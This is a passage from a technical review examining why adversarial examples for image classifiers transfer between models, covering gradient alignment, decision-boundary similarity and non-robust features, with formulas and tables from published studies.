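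The linear account predicts the gap between 84.6 and 54.3 per cent. The 54.3 per cent itself is harder to explain, since it comes from the RBF network, which was chosen for not being linear. Goodfellow and colleagues infer that this network's behaviour has a strong linear component, because it also agreed with softmax regression 53.6 per cent of the time. This reasoning makes the hypothesis hard to refute, because any model's agreement counts as a sign of linearity. Some digits also look alike, so two models could both read a damaged 4 as a 9 without having similar weights. The experiment does not compare these mistakes with images that both models misread for ordinary reasons. The researchers claimed only that linear behaviour explains a significant proportion of the shared mistakes.

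Liu and colleagues used VGG-16 to make one-step adversarial examples from ImageNet images, then counted how often two networks made the same mistake. When both misclassified an image, they chose the same wrong label in 13 to 43 per cent of cases, depending on the pair and on whether the step used the gradient or its sign. If errors were spread evenly over the 999 wrong classes, they would match 0.1 per cent of the time. Under an iterated attack from VGG-16, "jigsaw puzzle" alone made up 7 to 15 per cent of each network's wrong answers, but clustering on that scale would produce agreement of only a few per cent. ResNet-50 and ResNet-101 agreed most often. VGG-16, which supplied the gradient, agreed with the other networks in only 15 to 23 per cent of cases, so the wrong label seems to depend on the attacked network at least as much as on the direction of the perturbation.

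### The first-order formula

The linear account becomes a prediction once we write down how far a borrowed perturbation moves the victim's loss. Let g_s and g_v be the loss gradients of the source and the victim at the original image, both computed with the correct class. For a small perturbation δ,

L_v(x + δ, y) ≈ L_v(x, y) + δ · g_v

With an L2 budget, the attacker steps a distance ε along the source gradient, so δ = ε · g_s / ‖g_s‖₂. Substituting this gives

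rise in the victim's loss ≈ ε · (g_s · g_v) / ‖g_s‖₂ = ε · ‖g_v‖₂ · cos θ

where θ is the angle between the two gradients. A white-box attack on the victim would follow g_v itself and raise the loss by ε · ‖g_v‖₂. The cosine is therefore the share of the white-box effect that survives the transfer. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, derived this result and adopted the cosine as their measure of gradient alignment.

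For two linear binary classifiers, the result is exact. A step of length ε along the source's gradient moves the image ε · cos θ towards the victim's boundary, where θ is the angle between the two models' gradients. The victim errs if its boundary is closer than that. A transferred attack of size ε therefore has the same effect on the victim as a white-box attack of size ε · cos θ, so if cos θ is 0.5, the transferred attack needs a perturbation twice as large as the white-box attack.

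With an L∞ budget, the attacker uses only the sign of each entry, δ = ε · sign(g_s), and

rise in the victim's loss ≈ ε · Σᵢ sign(g_s,i) · g_v,i

The attack's change to a pixel value raises the victim's loss if the two gradients have the same sign there and lowers it if they don't, in proportion to the size of the victim's gradient at that pixel value. A white-box attack raises the loss by ε · ‖g_v‖₁, where ‖g_v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute entries of the victim's gradient. If the signs agree on pixel values that make up 60 per cent of that sum, the transferred attack has 60 − 40 = 20 per cent of the white-box effect.

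The formula also shows how transfer can be asymmetric. The cosine is the same in both directions, but the gradient norm is the victim's. If model A's gradient has norm 4 and model B's has norm 1, with a cosine of 0.3 and ε = 0.5, then examples from A raise B's loss by 0.15, while examples from B raise A's loss by 0.6. Models also differ in how much the loss must rise before the prediction changes, so the model with the larger gradient is not always easier to fool.

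An L∞ budget adds another asymmetry, because taking signs discards the sizes of the entries in the source model's gradient. For example, if the gradients over two pixels are (3, 1) for model A and (1, −2) for model B, their cosine is positive, at 0.14. But A's sign step, (1, 1), lowers B's loss by ε, whereas a white-box attack would raise it by 3ε. B's sign step, (1, −1), raises A's loss by 2ε, half as much as a white-box attack would.

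Goodfellow and colleagues found that an adversarially trained maxout network misclassified 19.6 per cent of the adversarial examples made on an ordinary one, while the ordinary network misclassified 40.9 per cent of those made on the adversarially trained one. A smaller gradient in the adversarially trained network would produce this asymmetry, though they did not report gradient norms. It would not explain why white-box FGSM fooled that network on only 17.9 per cent of images, slightly fewer than the transferred examples did. Under the first-order formula, no transferred step can raise the loss more than the network's own gradient step, so the loss must have curved enough within the budget to make the white-box step less effective than the formula predicts.

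### Alignment measured on digits and malware

Demontis and colleagues tested the formula on two binary classification tasks. The first was to distinguish 8s from 9s in MNIST. They trained sources and victims on separate sets of 5,900 digits and perturbed 1,000 test digits under L2 budgets of up to 5, with pixel values between 0 and 1. They repeated this ten times with different data. The second task was to distinguish malicious Android applications from legitimate ones using 5,000 features, each either present or absent. The attacker could add up to 30 features to each of 1,000 malicious applications to make it look legitimate.

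The models were three linear classifiers (support vector machines, logistic regression and ridge), support vector machines with curved boundaries, small neural networks, and random forests, which take a vote among many decision trees. Each had a strongly and a weakly constrained version. Random forests have no gradient, so they were used only as targets.

On the digits, pairs of models with a higher cosine also had a higher ratio of transferred error to white-box error at ε = 1, as the formula predicts. The correlation was statistically significant by two measures, and the malware experiments confirmed the main findings. Alignment also correlated with the similarity between the perturbations computed on the two models, but this is weaker evidence because the best L2 perturbation for a linear model is the gradient direction, which makes the two quantities nearly the same. Six of the ten differentiable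 models were linear, so this is a favourable setting for a first-order theory. The pairs also reuse the same models, so they provide less independent evidence than the same number of unrelated pairs would.

The other factor in the formula, the size of the victim's gradient, predicted vulnerability only within one learning algorithm. The weakly constrained version of each algorithm had larger gradients and was easier to fool in white-box tests. Across algorithms the relation failed, and the model with the largest gradients, a logistic classifier, was not the most vulnerable. There is a simple reason to expect this. If we multiply all of a linear model's scores by ten, its gradient also becomes ten times as long, but its decision boundary stays where it was. (Demontis and colleagues also studied how the source's complexity affects transfer, which bears on the choice of source.)

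The random forests show that transfer does not require aligned gradients, since they misclassified many of the digits perturbed on other models, even at small budgets. The researchers found one tree that separated 8s from 9s by testing whether a certain pixel exceeded 0.002. The attack had raised that pixel from 0 to 0.028. An L2 perturbation changes nearly every pixel slightly, so it is likely to cross some threshold on every path through a tree. The forests were much more robust on malware, where the attacker could change only a few features.

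### Nearly orthogonal gradients on ImageNet

Liu and colleagues raised the main objection to the linear account in 2016. For each of 100 photographs, they computed the cosine between the gradients of every pair of their five ImageNet networks. The averages were between 0.01 and 0.04. They described the gradients as almost orthogonal and concluded that Goodfellow and colleagues' hypothesis does not hold for models of this size.

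In so many dimensions, however, a small cosine can still have a large effect. An image of 224 × 224 pixels with three colours has 150,528 values. The cosine between a random direction and any fixed gradient averages zero, with a typical magnitude of about 1/√150,528, or 0.0026. Perturbations with the measured cosines of 0.01 to 0.04 would therefore move the victim's loss about 4 to 16 times as far as a typical random perturbation of the same length. Random perturbations also lower the loss as often as they raise it, whereas all ten measured average cosines are positive.

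The factors may be too high, because gradients of image classifiers need not spread evenly over all 150,528 dimensions. If both gradients lay within the same 10,000 dimensions, chance alone would produce cosines of about 0.01 on single images. The average over many images would still be close to zero, so chance does not explain the positive averages.

Liu and colleagues' published transfer rates allow a more direct check. The table groups the network pairs by their mean cosine and gives the percentage of images that the victim misclassified, averaged over both directions of transfer. The small perturbations come from their iterated attack and have a distortion of 1.2 to 1.6 on the 0–255 scale. The large ones are single L2 gradient steps with a distortion of about 23.5.

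| Mean cosine | Pairs | Small perturbation | Large step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | ResNet-101 and ResNet-152 | 15.0 | 84.0 |
| 0.03 | ResNet-50 with each of the other ResNets | 9.8 | 83.0 |
| 0.02 | VGG-16 with each of the other networks | 8.9 | 81.9 |
| 0.01 | GoogLeNet with each of the ResNets | 3.0 | 82.3 |

With small perturbations, transfer rises with alignment, as the formula predicts, and the best-aligned pair has five times the transfer rate of the worst-aligned pairs. With large perturbations, the relation disappears. The small-perturbation results are suggestive at best. They rest on 100 images, the lowest rate is barely above what noise might cause, and the pairs with the highest cosines are also the most similar in design. Any theory in which similar networks share weaknesses would predict the same order.

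It is also doubtful that cosines this small explain the large-step results. By the linear formula, a step with a distortion of 23.5 and a cosine of 0.02 has the same effect on the victim as a white-box step of 0.47. The small perturbations that fooled every source network on every image were about three times that size, although Liu and colleagues did not look for the smallest that would work. An effect of 0.47 might be enough for many photographs, especially if the cosine is well above average on some of them, but the data don't show that it is enough for four in five.

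The first-order effect is an even weaker explanation for errors caused by random noise. At the same distortion, noise typically amounts to a white-box step of only 0.06, and half the time it points the wrong way. Yet the Gaussian noise in Liu and colleagues' control test made the networks err on up to a third of the photographs. Large perturbations must therefore also do damage that the victim's gradient at the original image does not capture. The direction still matters greatly, since the one-step examples caused errors far more often than the noise did.

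### Iterated attacks and curvature

After many steps, an iterated attack's perturbation can point in quite a different direction from the source's gradient at the original image. The victim's gradient changes along the way too. The exact rise in its loss is

L_v(x + δ, y) − L_v(x, y) = ∫₀¹ δ · ∇L_v(x + tδ, y) dt

which adds up the victim's slope at every point on the straight line from the original image to the adversarial one. The cosine at the starting point describes only t = 0. Two networks could have nearly orthogonal gradients there and still both slope upwards along most of the line.

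Curvature matters at shorter steps in a transferred attack than in a white-box one. If the gradient of the loss changes by at most β per unit of distance, curvature can add or subtract up to βε²/2 over a step of length ε. In a white-box attack, the first-order rise in the loss is ε · ‖g_v‖₂, which curvature can outweigh only once ε exceeds 2‖g_v‖₂/β. In a transferred attack, the first-order rise is multiplied by the cosine between the two models' gradients, and so is this threshold. At a cosine of 0.02, the linear approximation can therefore fail at a step fifty times shorter.

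Liu and colleagues saw strong curvature in their slice around a photograph of an anemone fish. Moving the image along VGG-16's gradient soon took it out of the region the networks classified correctly. Moving it the opposite way should have made the correct class more probable, but this also reached the boundary much sooner than moving in a random direction. In a linear model, moving against the gradient would never reach the boundary. They attribute the result to the gradient's direction changing as the distortion grows.

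### Bounds that include smoothness

*TRS* (2021) gives two theorems that use the cosine and the smoothness to bound the probability that an L2-limited perturbation transfers. An example transfers if both models classify the original correctly and the perturbed version fools both. Both models must be β-smooth, in the sense just given, everywhere and for every class. The targeted and untargeted versions of the theorems are similar in form, and this section gives the untargeted ones.

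The lower bound uses S_min, the lowest cosine between the two models' gradients over all inputs and classes:

P(transfer) ≥ q − (e_s + e_v) − [ε(2 − q) − c_s q] / (ε − c_v) − [εq / (ε − c_v)] · √(2 − 2S_min)

Here q is the attack's guaranteed white-box success rate on the source, and e_s and e_v are the two models' error rates on unaltered images. For each image, the proof estimates how far one must move along a model's gradient before the loss for the correct class overtakes the loss for the most likely wrong class. c_s is the smallest such distance for the source, minus an allowance for curvature, and c_v is the largest such distance for the victim, plus an allowance for curvature. The formula makes sense only if ε is greater than c_v. The last term shrinks as the gradients align, so higher similarity raises the guaranteed level of transfer.

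The guarantee is very loose. Even if the two models are identical, so that every successful example transfers, the bound is zero or below. In that case S_min is 1 and the last term vanishes, but c_s is a minimum and cannot exceed c_v, a maximum over the same images. For different models, the bound can be positive only if the victim is much easier to fool than the source. If c_v is not negative, S_min must also be above 0.5. Liu and colleagues found average cosines of at most 0.04, and the lowest cosine cannot exceed the average. The theorem therefore guarantees no transfer between their networks, although four out of five one-step examples transferred.

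The upper bound uses S_max, the highest cosine over all inputs and classes, and B, the greatest length that either model's gradient can have:

P(transfer) ≤ (ℓ_s + ℓ_v) / [ L_min − εB · (1 + √((1 + S_max)/2)) − βε² ]

ℓ_s and ℓ_v are the models' average losses on unaltered images, and L_min is the smallest loss that either model gives to any wrong class on any of those images. The bound applies only while the denominator is positive.

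The square root comes from finding the best compromise between two gradients. If their cosine is S, the best single perturbation lies midway between them and has a cosine of √((1 + S)/2) with each. For orthogonal gradients this is 0.71, so one perturbation can keep 71 per cent of the white-box effect on both models at once. Two models with orthogonal gradients can therefore share adversarial examples, but an attacker who follows only one model's gradient won't find them. This fits the success of Mahmood and colleagues' joint attack on a transformer and a convolutional network.

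How much S_max affects the upper bound depends on the budget. Suppose the average losses sum to 0.1, L_min is 3 and βε² is 0.1. With εB = 1, the bound is 8 per cent for orthogonal gradients and 11 per cent for identical ones, so the guarantee comes almost entirely from the small budget. With εB = 1.4, the bound is 20 per cent for orthogonal gradients and 100 per cent for identical ones. The bound soon stops applying at larger budgets.

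Real classifiers will rarely satisfy even these conditions. If either model assigns a wrong class a probability of 60 per cent on even one image, L_min is at most 0.51, and εB must then be below about 0.3 for the bound to apply. Like S_min and S_max, L_min depends on the most extreme case in the data, whereas a transfer rate is an average. So neither theorem is much use for predicting the transfer rate between two given networks.

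The bounds are more useful for showing which quantities matter. Both tighten as β falls, meaning as the models become smoother, so the cosine similarity between gradients is most informative about transfer when the models are smooth. Without smoothness, a low cosine guarantees little, because two models' decision boundaries can be arbitrarily close while their gradients are orthogonal almost everywhere. *TRS* reports that a group of networks trained only to have dissimilar gradients still shared adversarial examples.

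## Do similar decision boundaries explain transfer?

An untargeted attack succeeds once it moves the image across the victim's decision boundary, regardless of the victim's gradient direction at the original image. Two networks with nearly orthogonal gradients can therefore share adversarial examples if their boundaries lie in nearly the same places. Tramèr and colleagues argued in 2017 that different models' boundaries do lie close together, mostly from experiments on MNIST. They counted how many different directions lead from an image to an error in both models, and measured the distance between the two boundaries along a given direction.

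### Counting the directions that lead to an error

Two models' adversarial examples for an image are more likely to overlap if each model's examples fill a wide region of the space around the image rather than a thin sliver. Tramèr and colleagues measured this width by looking for orthogonal perturbations (ones at right angles to each other) that each cause an error on the same image. The space that these perturbations span is called an adversarial subspace.

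Their method relies on the same first-order approximation as the cosine formula. Let g be the source's loss gradient at the image, and suppose that the source errs once its loss has risen by γ. A perturbation of length ε in the direction of a unit vector r then causes an error if

ε · (g · r) ≥ γ

Dividing both sides by ε‖g‖, the effect of a step straight along the gradient, gives

cos(g, r) ≥ α, where α = γ / (ε‖g‖)

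So α is the fraction of the full gradient step's effect that is enough to cause an error. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared cosines between g and any set of orthogonal directions add up to at most 1. If k directions each have a cosine of at least α, then kα² ≤ 1, so k is at most 1/α². We can reach this limit by rotating k orthogonal directions until g makes the same angle with all of them, which gives each a cosine of 1/√k. With α = 0.15, 1/α² is 44.4, so there can be up to 44 directions, and with α = 0.2 there can be up to 25.

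The paper prints α = ε‖g‖/γ, which is the reciprocal of the correct value. Both this formula and the paper's verbal summary wrongly imply that the number of directions grows with γ and shrinks with the budget ε. The correct number is (ε‖g‖/γ)², so doubling the budget quadruples it. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017), which Tramèr wrote with several of the same colleagues, gives the bound correctly. The error doesn't necessarily affect the measurements, because the researchers tried several values of γ and counted only perturbations that actually made the network misclassify the input.

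They used an L2 budget of 5, with pixel values between 0 and 1. Over MNIST's 784 pixels, this is a root-mean-square change of 0.18 per pixel, nearly twice the size of the lengthened perturbations in Szegedy and colleagues' experiments. The table gives the average number of directions for two pairs of networks, and how often random mixtures of these perturbations, again of length 5, fooled each network.

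| Pair of networks | Directions that fool the source | Of these, directions that fool the victim | Mixtures that fool the source | Mixtures that fool the victim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 44.28 | 24.87 | 99% | 89% |
| Convolutional | 15.18 | 2.24 | 80% | 63% |

The paper's abstract reports that adversarial examples span a space of about 25 dimensions. That figure holds for the two fully connected networks, between which 56 per cent of the directions transferred. Only 15 per cent, or about two directions, transferred between the convolutional networks, which are more similar to the image classifiers in the rest of the transfer literature. Later work repeats the 25-dimension figure. *Adversarial Attacks of Vision Tasks in the Past 10 Years* (2024) at least states that it comes from MNIST, but *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks* (2025) cites it as a general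 finding.

Few of the separate directions fooled the convolutional victim, but 63 per cent of the mixtures did, probably because mixtures lie much closer to the gradient. Each of 15 directions has a cosine of about 0.26 with the gradient, while a random mixture with positive weights has a cosine of about 0.8. Most mixtures are therefore similar to an ordinary gradient step, which transferred between these two networks 69 per cent of the time, so their high success rate is weak evidence of a broad shared region.

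The number of directions can't explain the overlap by itself either. Two 44-dimensional subspaces placed at random in a 784-dimensional space would meet only at the original image. If the models share 25 directions, or even two, their adversarial regions must be oriented alike, and the number of directions doesn't explain why. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* also notes that "subspace" is the wrong word, because the set excludes the unperturbed image. "Cone" is better, and the cone's measured dimension changes with the perturbation budget.

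The same paper extended the count to the L∞ norm and to Inception-v3 on ImageNet. The researchers searched for up to 100 directions around each of 500 images and found more than 50 for 30 per cent of the images. They counted directions only on Inception-v3, so the result does not estimate how many another ImageNet network would share. Such numbers also depend on searching near the gradient. *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* (2023) restricted attacks on ImageNet images to a subspace fixed in advance, and adversarial examples were hard to find in small subspaces even with a large budget.

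In the malware data, Tramèr and colleagues looked for separate groups of at most ten features, out of 1,000, that would each change the model's prediction if flipped. On average, they found 42 such groups per application, and 22 of these also fooled the victim model. Flipping ten random features as a control caused no more errors than usual, so the size of the change cannot explain why these groups fooled the models.

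### How far apart are the boundaries?

For the distance measurements, Tramèr and colleagues moved away from an image x along a unit vector d until the prediction changed. The minimum distance is the length of that walk:

MinDist(f, x) = the smallest t > 0 for which f(x + t·d) ≠ f(x)

The inter-boundary distance compares two models along the same line:

InterDist(f₁, f₂, x) = |MinDist(f₁, x) − MinDist(f₂, x)|

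Each walk moved in steps of 0.05 in one of three kinds of direction: towards an adversarial example, towards the nearest test image of another class, or towards a random point that the model assigns to another class. The models were logistic regression, a support vector machine and a neural network.

In all three kinds of direction, most pairs of models had boundaries that were closer to each other than to the data. For example, in the direction of the nearest image from another class, logistic regression's boundary was about 4 from the data, and the other models' boundaries were within 1 of it. The main exception was the support vector machine as a source. Its adversarial directions reached the other models' boundaries at quite different distances. The researchers attribute this to the way it is built from separate classifiers, one for each digit against the rest, which changes the problem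 the attack has to solve.

These distances explain why a perturbation that overshoots the source's boundary tends to cross the victim's too. If the source's boundary is at distance m in some direction and the gap between the boundaries is b, the victim's boundary is at most m + b away, so any longer perturbation in that direction crosses both. This fits Szegedy and colleagues' finding that lengthened perturbations transferred more often.

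The perturbation budget was large enough, on average, to cross the decision boundary of even an adversarially trained victim. Along adversarial directions, the source network's boundary was an average of 1.64 away from the image. The average distance between the source's boundary and the victim's was 0.32 for an ordinary victim and 0.63 for an adversarially trained one. On average, a perturbation of length 1.96 was therefore enough to cross both boundaries with the ordinary victim, and 2.27 was enough with the adversarially trained one. The budget was 5. A budget of 2.1 would have been enough for the ordinary victim but perhaps not for the adversarially trained one. These are averages over the test set, so they don't guarantee success on any given image.

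The counts and distances are related, so they are not independent evidence. In a linear classifier whose boundary is at distance m, a step of length ε causes an error if its cosine with the gradient is at least m/ε, so up to (ε/m)² mutually orthogonal directions can cause errors. A distance of 1.64 and a budget of 5 would give 9 directions, far fewer than the average of 44 found on the fully connected source. Part of the gap may arise because the two experiments used different source networks and because the most vulnerable images, with over 200 directions each, raise the average. The gap still suggests that the linear model is only a rough approximation at this budget.

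If adversarial training barely moves the boundary, something else must explain its success against white-box attacks. Tramèr and colleagues suggest gradient masking, in which training leaves the boundary roughly in place but makes the gradient at the image a poor indicator of where it lies. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* found strong evidence of this in an adversarially trained Inception-v3. A one-step white-box attack towards the least likely class, with a perturbation limit of 16/256, raised the model's error rate only from 22.0 to 26.6 per cent. The most effective of 20 attacks transferred from other networks raised it to 40.8 per cent. Adding a small random step to the white-box attack before computing the gradient raised it to 64.8 per cent.

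The result may not hold for stronger adversarial training. In the networks that Awad and colleagues tested in 2025, adversarial training prevented most of the damage from transferred examples, so it had probably moved the decision boundaries further from the inputs, at least in the directions that attacks on ordinary networks follow.

### The boundaries of ImageNet networks

In Liu and colleagues' slice around the photograph of an anemone fish, the five networks' boundaries around the correct class nearly coincided, even though their gradients were almost orthogonal. But only VGG-16 had a small hole inside its correct region where it misclassified images.

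The hole may explain why small perturbations transfer so badly. A search for the nearest error on VGG-16 could end inside the hole, at an image that every other network still classifies correctly. A longer perturbation could pass through the hole and reach the outer boundary that all five networks share. This fits the low transfer rates of the paper's iterated attack at small distortions. However, the slice contained VGG-16's gradient, so its holes were the easiest to find. The other networks may have holes in directions that the slice missed.

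Holes also complicate the distance measurements, because the minimum distance is measured to the first error, which could be the near edge of a hole. For one image, Liu and colleagues moved along VGG-16's gradient and recorded ResNet-152's predictions. ResNet-152 soon made an error, but it returned to the correct class more than once before it stayed wrong, and they counted four separate intervals of error. Lengthening a perturbation can therefore take it back across the victim's boundary, so it makes transfer more likely but doesn't guarantee it.

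The networks' agreement also did not extend far beyond the boundary. As the fish image moved along VGG-16's gradient, all three ResNets first misclassified it as an orange. Further out, even the ResNets predicted different classes, which is consistent with the difficulty of making several models predict the same target class.

*Teach Me to Trick* (2025) found a similar contrast between near and distant boundaries, using a student network trained to imitate several teacher networks as the source. One-step attacks on the student transferred well to a separate victim, but PGD examples made on the student transferred less well than those made on the teachers together. In the plots, the student's boundary enclosed a small, nearly circular region around the image, while the teachers' boundaries enclosed large, irregular ones. The paper suggests that the student had learned the initial gradient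 direction but not the more distant boundaries that a multi-step attack encounters.

### Does this explain transfer or restate it?

An untargeted adversarial example transfers when the line from the original image to the perturbed one ends beyond the victim's decision boundary as well as the source's. Finding that the two boundaries are close along such lines is therefore almost the same observation as finding that the examples transfer. For example, *Understanding Deep Learning via Decision Boundary* (2022) measures boundary similarity between two training runs of one algorithm by the share of inputs on which the finished networks disagree. If the inputs are adversarial examples that fool one of the networks, low disagreement simply means high transfer. Disagreement on ordinary images is little guide to transfer, because two networks with 98 per cent accuracy can disagree on at most 4 per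 cent of those images, wherever their boundaries lie between them.

Measurements that don't involve an attack are more informative. Tramèr and colleagues found that models' boundaries were also close together in random directions and in directions toward another class, which transfer doesn't require. In *Can Neural Nets Learn the Same Model Twice?* (2022), Somepalli, Fowl and colleagues plotted the decision regions of separately trained networks and found strong similarity between runs of one architecture, but visible differences between architectures. Those differences fit the lower transfer rates that Mahmood and colleagues measured between ResNets and transformers.

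Somepalli and colleagues found that very narrow and very wide networks have highly reproducible boundaries, while networks with just enough capacity to fit their training data have fragmented boundaries that change from run to run. If similar boundaries cause transfer, examples should transfer less often between two networks of this intermediate width, so measuring transfer at different widths would test the boundary account.

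But the account doesn't explain why separate training runs produce boundaries in the same places. In *A Theory of Transfer-Based Black-Box Attacks* (NeurIPS 2023), Chen and Liu call the explanation by similar boundaries "self-evident" but hard to characterise. They also argue that it contradicts an earlier finding by Papernot and colleagues, in which inaccurate source models produced examples that transferred. The contradiction is less clear than they suggest, because an inaccurate model's boundary must be wrong somewhere but could still be close to the victim's around the images the attacker perturbs.

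Chen and Liu propose a model in which natural images lie on a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than the space of all images. For two classes, each classifier is a product whose sign gives the predicted class:

f(x) = s(x) · m(x), with m(x) = (r − D) / (r + D)

The factor s depends on which class's region of the surface is closer to x, D is the distance from x to the surface, and r is a constant. On the surface, m equals 1 and the prediction depends only on s. When D equals r, m is zero, and when D is greater than r, m is negative, which reverses the prediction. For example, if r = 1 and an image has D = 1.5, then m = −0.2, so a classifier with s = 0.9 gives the image a score of −0.18 and switches to the wrong class.

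Suppose the source and victim have the same m, and the budget is at most half the smallest distance between two classes. For an image in a region the source has learned, the perturbation is too short to change the sign of s in either model. If the source's prediction changes, m must have turned negative, which also changes the victim's prediction, so every such adversarial example transfers. This holds even if the source assigned the original image to the wrong class, so the theory accommodates inaccurate sources.

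The points where m is zero form part of each model's decision boundary, so the theorem assumes a shared boundary and does not derive it from training. Under the theorem, the shared part may run alongside the surface of natural images and have little to do with where a model separates its classes. A companion result shows that transfer depends on this assumption. If each model's second factor is instead built around the regions that model has learned, the source's adversarial examples fail on the victim for images in those regions, except near the edge of a class.

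The empirical support is slight. Chen and Liu trained a two-layer network on points from a flat plane in three dimensions and found that its score fell as a point moved away from the plane. This is consistent with a weaker version of their assumption, but it doesn't test whether separately trained networks share the factor m. They also prove that ReLU networks can approximate their classifiers, though their bound on the number of parameters grows exponentially with the number of pixels. For these approximations, they guarantee only that a transferred example limits the victim's confidence, which may not change its prediction.

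They use the same model to explain why transfer attacks succeeded less often than other attacks that lack access to the victim's parameters. If the surface bends sharply, an image moving away from one part of it may approach another, and m may never turn negative within the budget. They say low success seems intrinsic to transfer. The high success rates of OPS in Wang, Ge and colleagues' 2026 benchmark make this claim less plausible.

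### Must accurate but vulnerable models share their errors?

Tramèr and colleagues also asked what could put boundaries in the same places. They considered the hypothesis that adversarial examples always transfer between two models that are both accurate and both vulnerable. One part of their answer uses a perturbation that depends only on the data. For two classes labelled +1 and −1, let v be half the difference between the average image of the first class and that of the second. The perturbation moves each image towards the other class's average:

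r = −ε · y · v / ‖v‖

The theorem treats a classifier as a mapping h, which turns the image into features, followed by a weighted sum w · h(x) plus a constant. A linear model uses the pixels as its features, and a neural network computes them in all its layers but the last. Let vₕ be half the difference between the class averages in feature space, and c its cosine with w. The perturbation moves the features by

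h(x + r) − h(x) = p · vₕ + q · u

where u has the same length as vₕ and is orthogonal to it. If c is well above the model's error rate, the perturbation fools the model with non-zero probability when

E(−y · p) ≥ 1 + ((1 − c)/c) · E|q|

where E stands for the average over the data. The features must, on average, move at least half the distance between the class averages, plus enough to cancel any sideways movement. In a linear model there is no sideways movement, so ε only has to be at least the length of v. For other models the published condition is too lenient. Its proof assumes that w can have a cosine of at most 1 − c with the sideways direction, when the limit is √(1 − c²). With c = 0.51, the factor in front of E|q| should be 1.69, and the paper's formula gives 0.96.

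The researchers tested the perturbation on telling 3s from 7s in MNIST, with ε = 4. Some of the perturbed images contain a faint trace of another digit, but a person can still read them easily. The last column below uses the published condition.

| Model | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy on shifted images | c | Condition met? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 98.2% | 39% | 0.55 | Yes |
| Quadratic | 99.3% | 51% | 0.51 | Yes |
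| Fully connected network | 99.3% | 43% | 0.68 | Yes |
| Convolutional network | 99.9% | 76% | 0.79 | No |

A quadratic model can also use products of two pixel values. Every linear or quadratic model tried on this task had low accuracy unless c was positive. To be accurate, these models thus seem to need the difference between class averages, which gives them a common weakness. The boundary measurements don't identify a cause of this kind. This explanation works least well for the convolutional network, which has the highest c but still classifies 76 per cent of the shifted images correctly, because its features don't preserve the direction of the shift. On all ten digits, a similar perturbation with an L∞ norm of at most 0.3 reduced accuracy to 2 per cent for the linear model and 66 per cent for the convolutional network.

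The hypothesis fails on an altered version of the task. On the original 3s and 7s, gradient-based adversarial examples with perturbations of length 4 transferred between a linear and a quadratic model more than 60 per cent of the time. Tramèr and colleagues then allowed negative pixel values and changed two pixels near the centre of every image. The two pixels had opposite signs in 3s and the same sign in 7s, so the sign of their product identifies the digit perfectly. The quadratic model can use this product, but the linear model cannot, since neither pixel is informative alone.

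The two models remained vulnerable to different small perturbations. Ordinary gradient examples fooled the linear model but didn't change the quadratic model's prediction. Changing the signs of the centre pixels to reverse the sign of their product fooled the quadratic model but not the linear one. An attacker could still fool both by combining the two perturbations.

The researchers built this dataset to make transfer fail, and they leave open whether any natural dataset behaves the same way. The dataset does show that accuracy and vulnerability don't guarantee transfer. The two models learned from the same images and labels, but their boundaries differed because they relied on different patterns.

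## Do shared non-robust features explain transfer?

Adversarial examples failed to transfer on Tramèr and colleagues' altered digits because the two models relied on different patterns. Ilyas and colleagues argued in 2019 that models trained on natural images share adversarial examples because they rely on the same patterns. On this account, many of the shared patterns are non-robust features, too faint for a person to notice. Training rewards a network only for accuracy, so the network learns to use these patterns alongside visible ones such as ears and tails. Another network trained on similar data will probably learn many of the same patterns.

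### Useful, robust and non-robust features

The definitions assume two classes, labelled +1 and −1. A feature is any function f that turns an image into a number, shifted and scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the data. It is useful if it correlates with the label:

E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

It is robust if it still correlates with the label after an attacker has made the worst change the perturbation budget allows:

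E[ min over allowed δ of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

A non-robust feature meets the first condition but not the second, even with γ = 0. It helps classify ordinary images, but an attacker can make it point to the wrong class on average.

A linear feature is easier to attack when images vary little along its pattern. Let v be a pattern of pixel changes with length 1, and let σ be the standard deviation of v · x over the data. If v · x is rescaled to have standard deviation 1, a perturbation of L2 length ε can shift it by up to ε/σ and so lower its correlation with the label from ρ to ρ − ε/σ. Suppose ρ is 0.6 and ε is 0.5. The correlation falls only to 0.5 if σ is 5, but to −1.9 if σ is 0.2. Since ρ cannot exceed 1, any linear feature with σ below ε is non-robust, however well it predicts the class.

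If two models use the pattern in the same way, a shift along v misleads both, so the adversarial example transfers. Ilyas and colleagues suggest that this is why Tramèr and colleagues found overlapping adversarial subspaces.

### Training on images that look mislabelled

Ilyas and colleagues tested whether adversarial perturbations contain useful features by training a new network on perturbed images. They first trained an ordinary ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, then perturbed every training image until this network assigned it to a chosen wrong class, using 100 steps of PGD and an L2 budget of 0.5. They relabelled each image as that wrong class. A perturbed dog labelled "cat" still looks like a dog, so the whole training set seems mislabelled to a person. They trained the new network on this set in the ordinary way and tested it on unaltered images with their correct labels.

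They chose the new labels either at random or by replacing each class with the next one in the list. They also ran the experiment with a budget of 3 on Restricted ImageNet, which groups some of ImageNet's classes into nine kinds of animal. The table gives percentage accuracy on the unaltered test images.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3 | 96.6 |
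| Perturbed images, random new labels | 63.3 | 87.9 |
| Perturbed images, systematic new labels | 43.7 | 64.4 |

Random guessing on CIFAR-10 would give 10 per cent accuracy. The chance level for Restricted ImageNet is less clear, because 118 of the 203 original classes are dog breeds. If the test images follow these proportions, a model that always answered "dog" would be right about 58 per cent of the time.

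The systematic labels are a stricter test than random labels, which can let a network learn from robust features. Suppose a robust feature has the value +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and the attacker can shift it by 0.1. With random labels, the feature is initially uncorrelated with the new label. The attack then shifts it by 0.1 towards each image's new label, creating a slight correlation that a network could learn from. In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) attributed at least 23.5 percentage points of an 88 per cent accuracy to robust features that entered a randomly labelled set in this way.

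With systematic labels, every cat is labelled "dog", and the feature's value on these images is still about +0.9. A network that learns this feature will classify unaltered images of cats as dogs. On CIFAR-10, a network that learned only from visible content would therefore predict the next class in the list and score close to zero. The 43.7 per cent accuracy must come from patterns in the perturbations that also occur in unaltered images, and those patterns were strong enough to outweigh visible evidence for the wrong answer.

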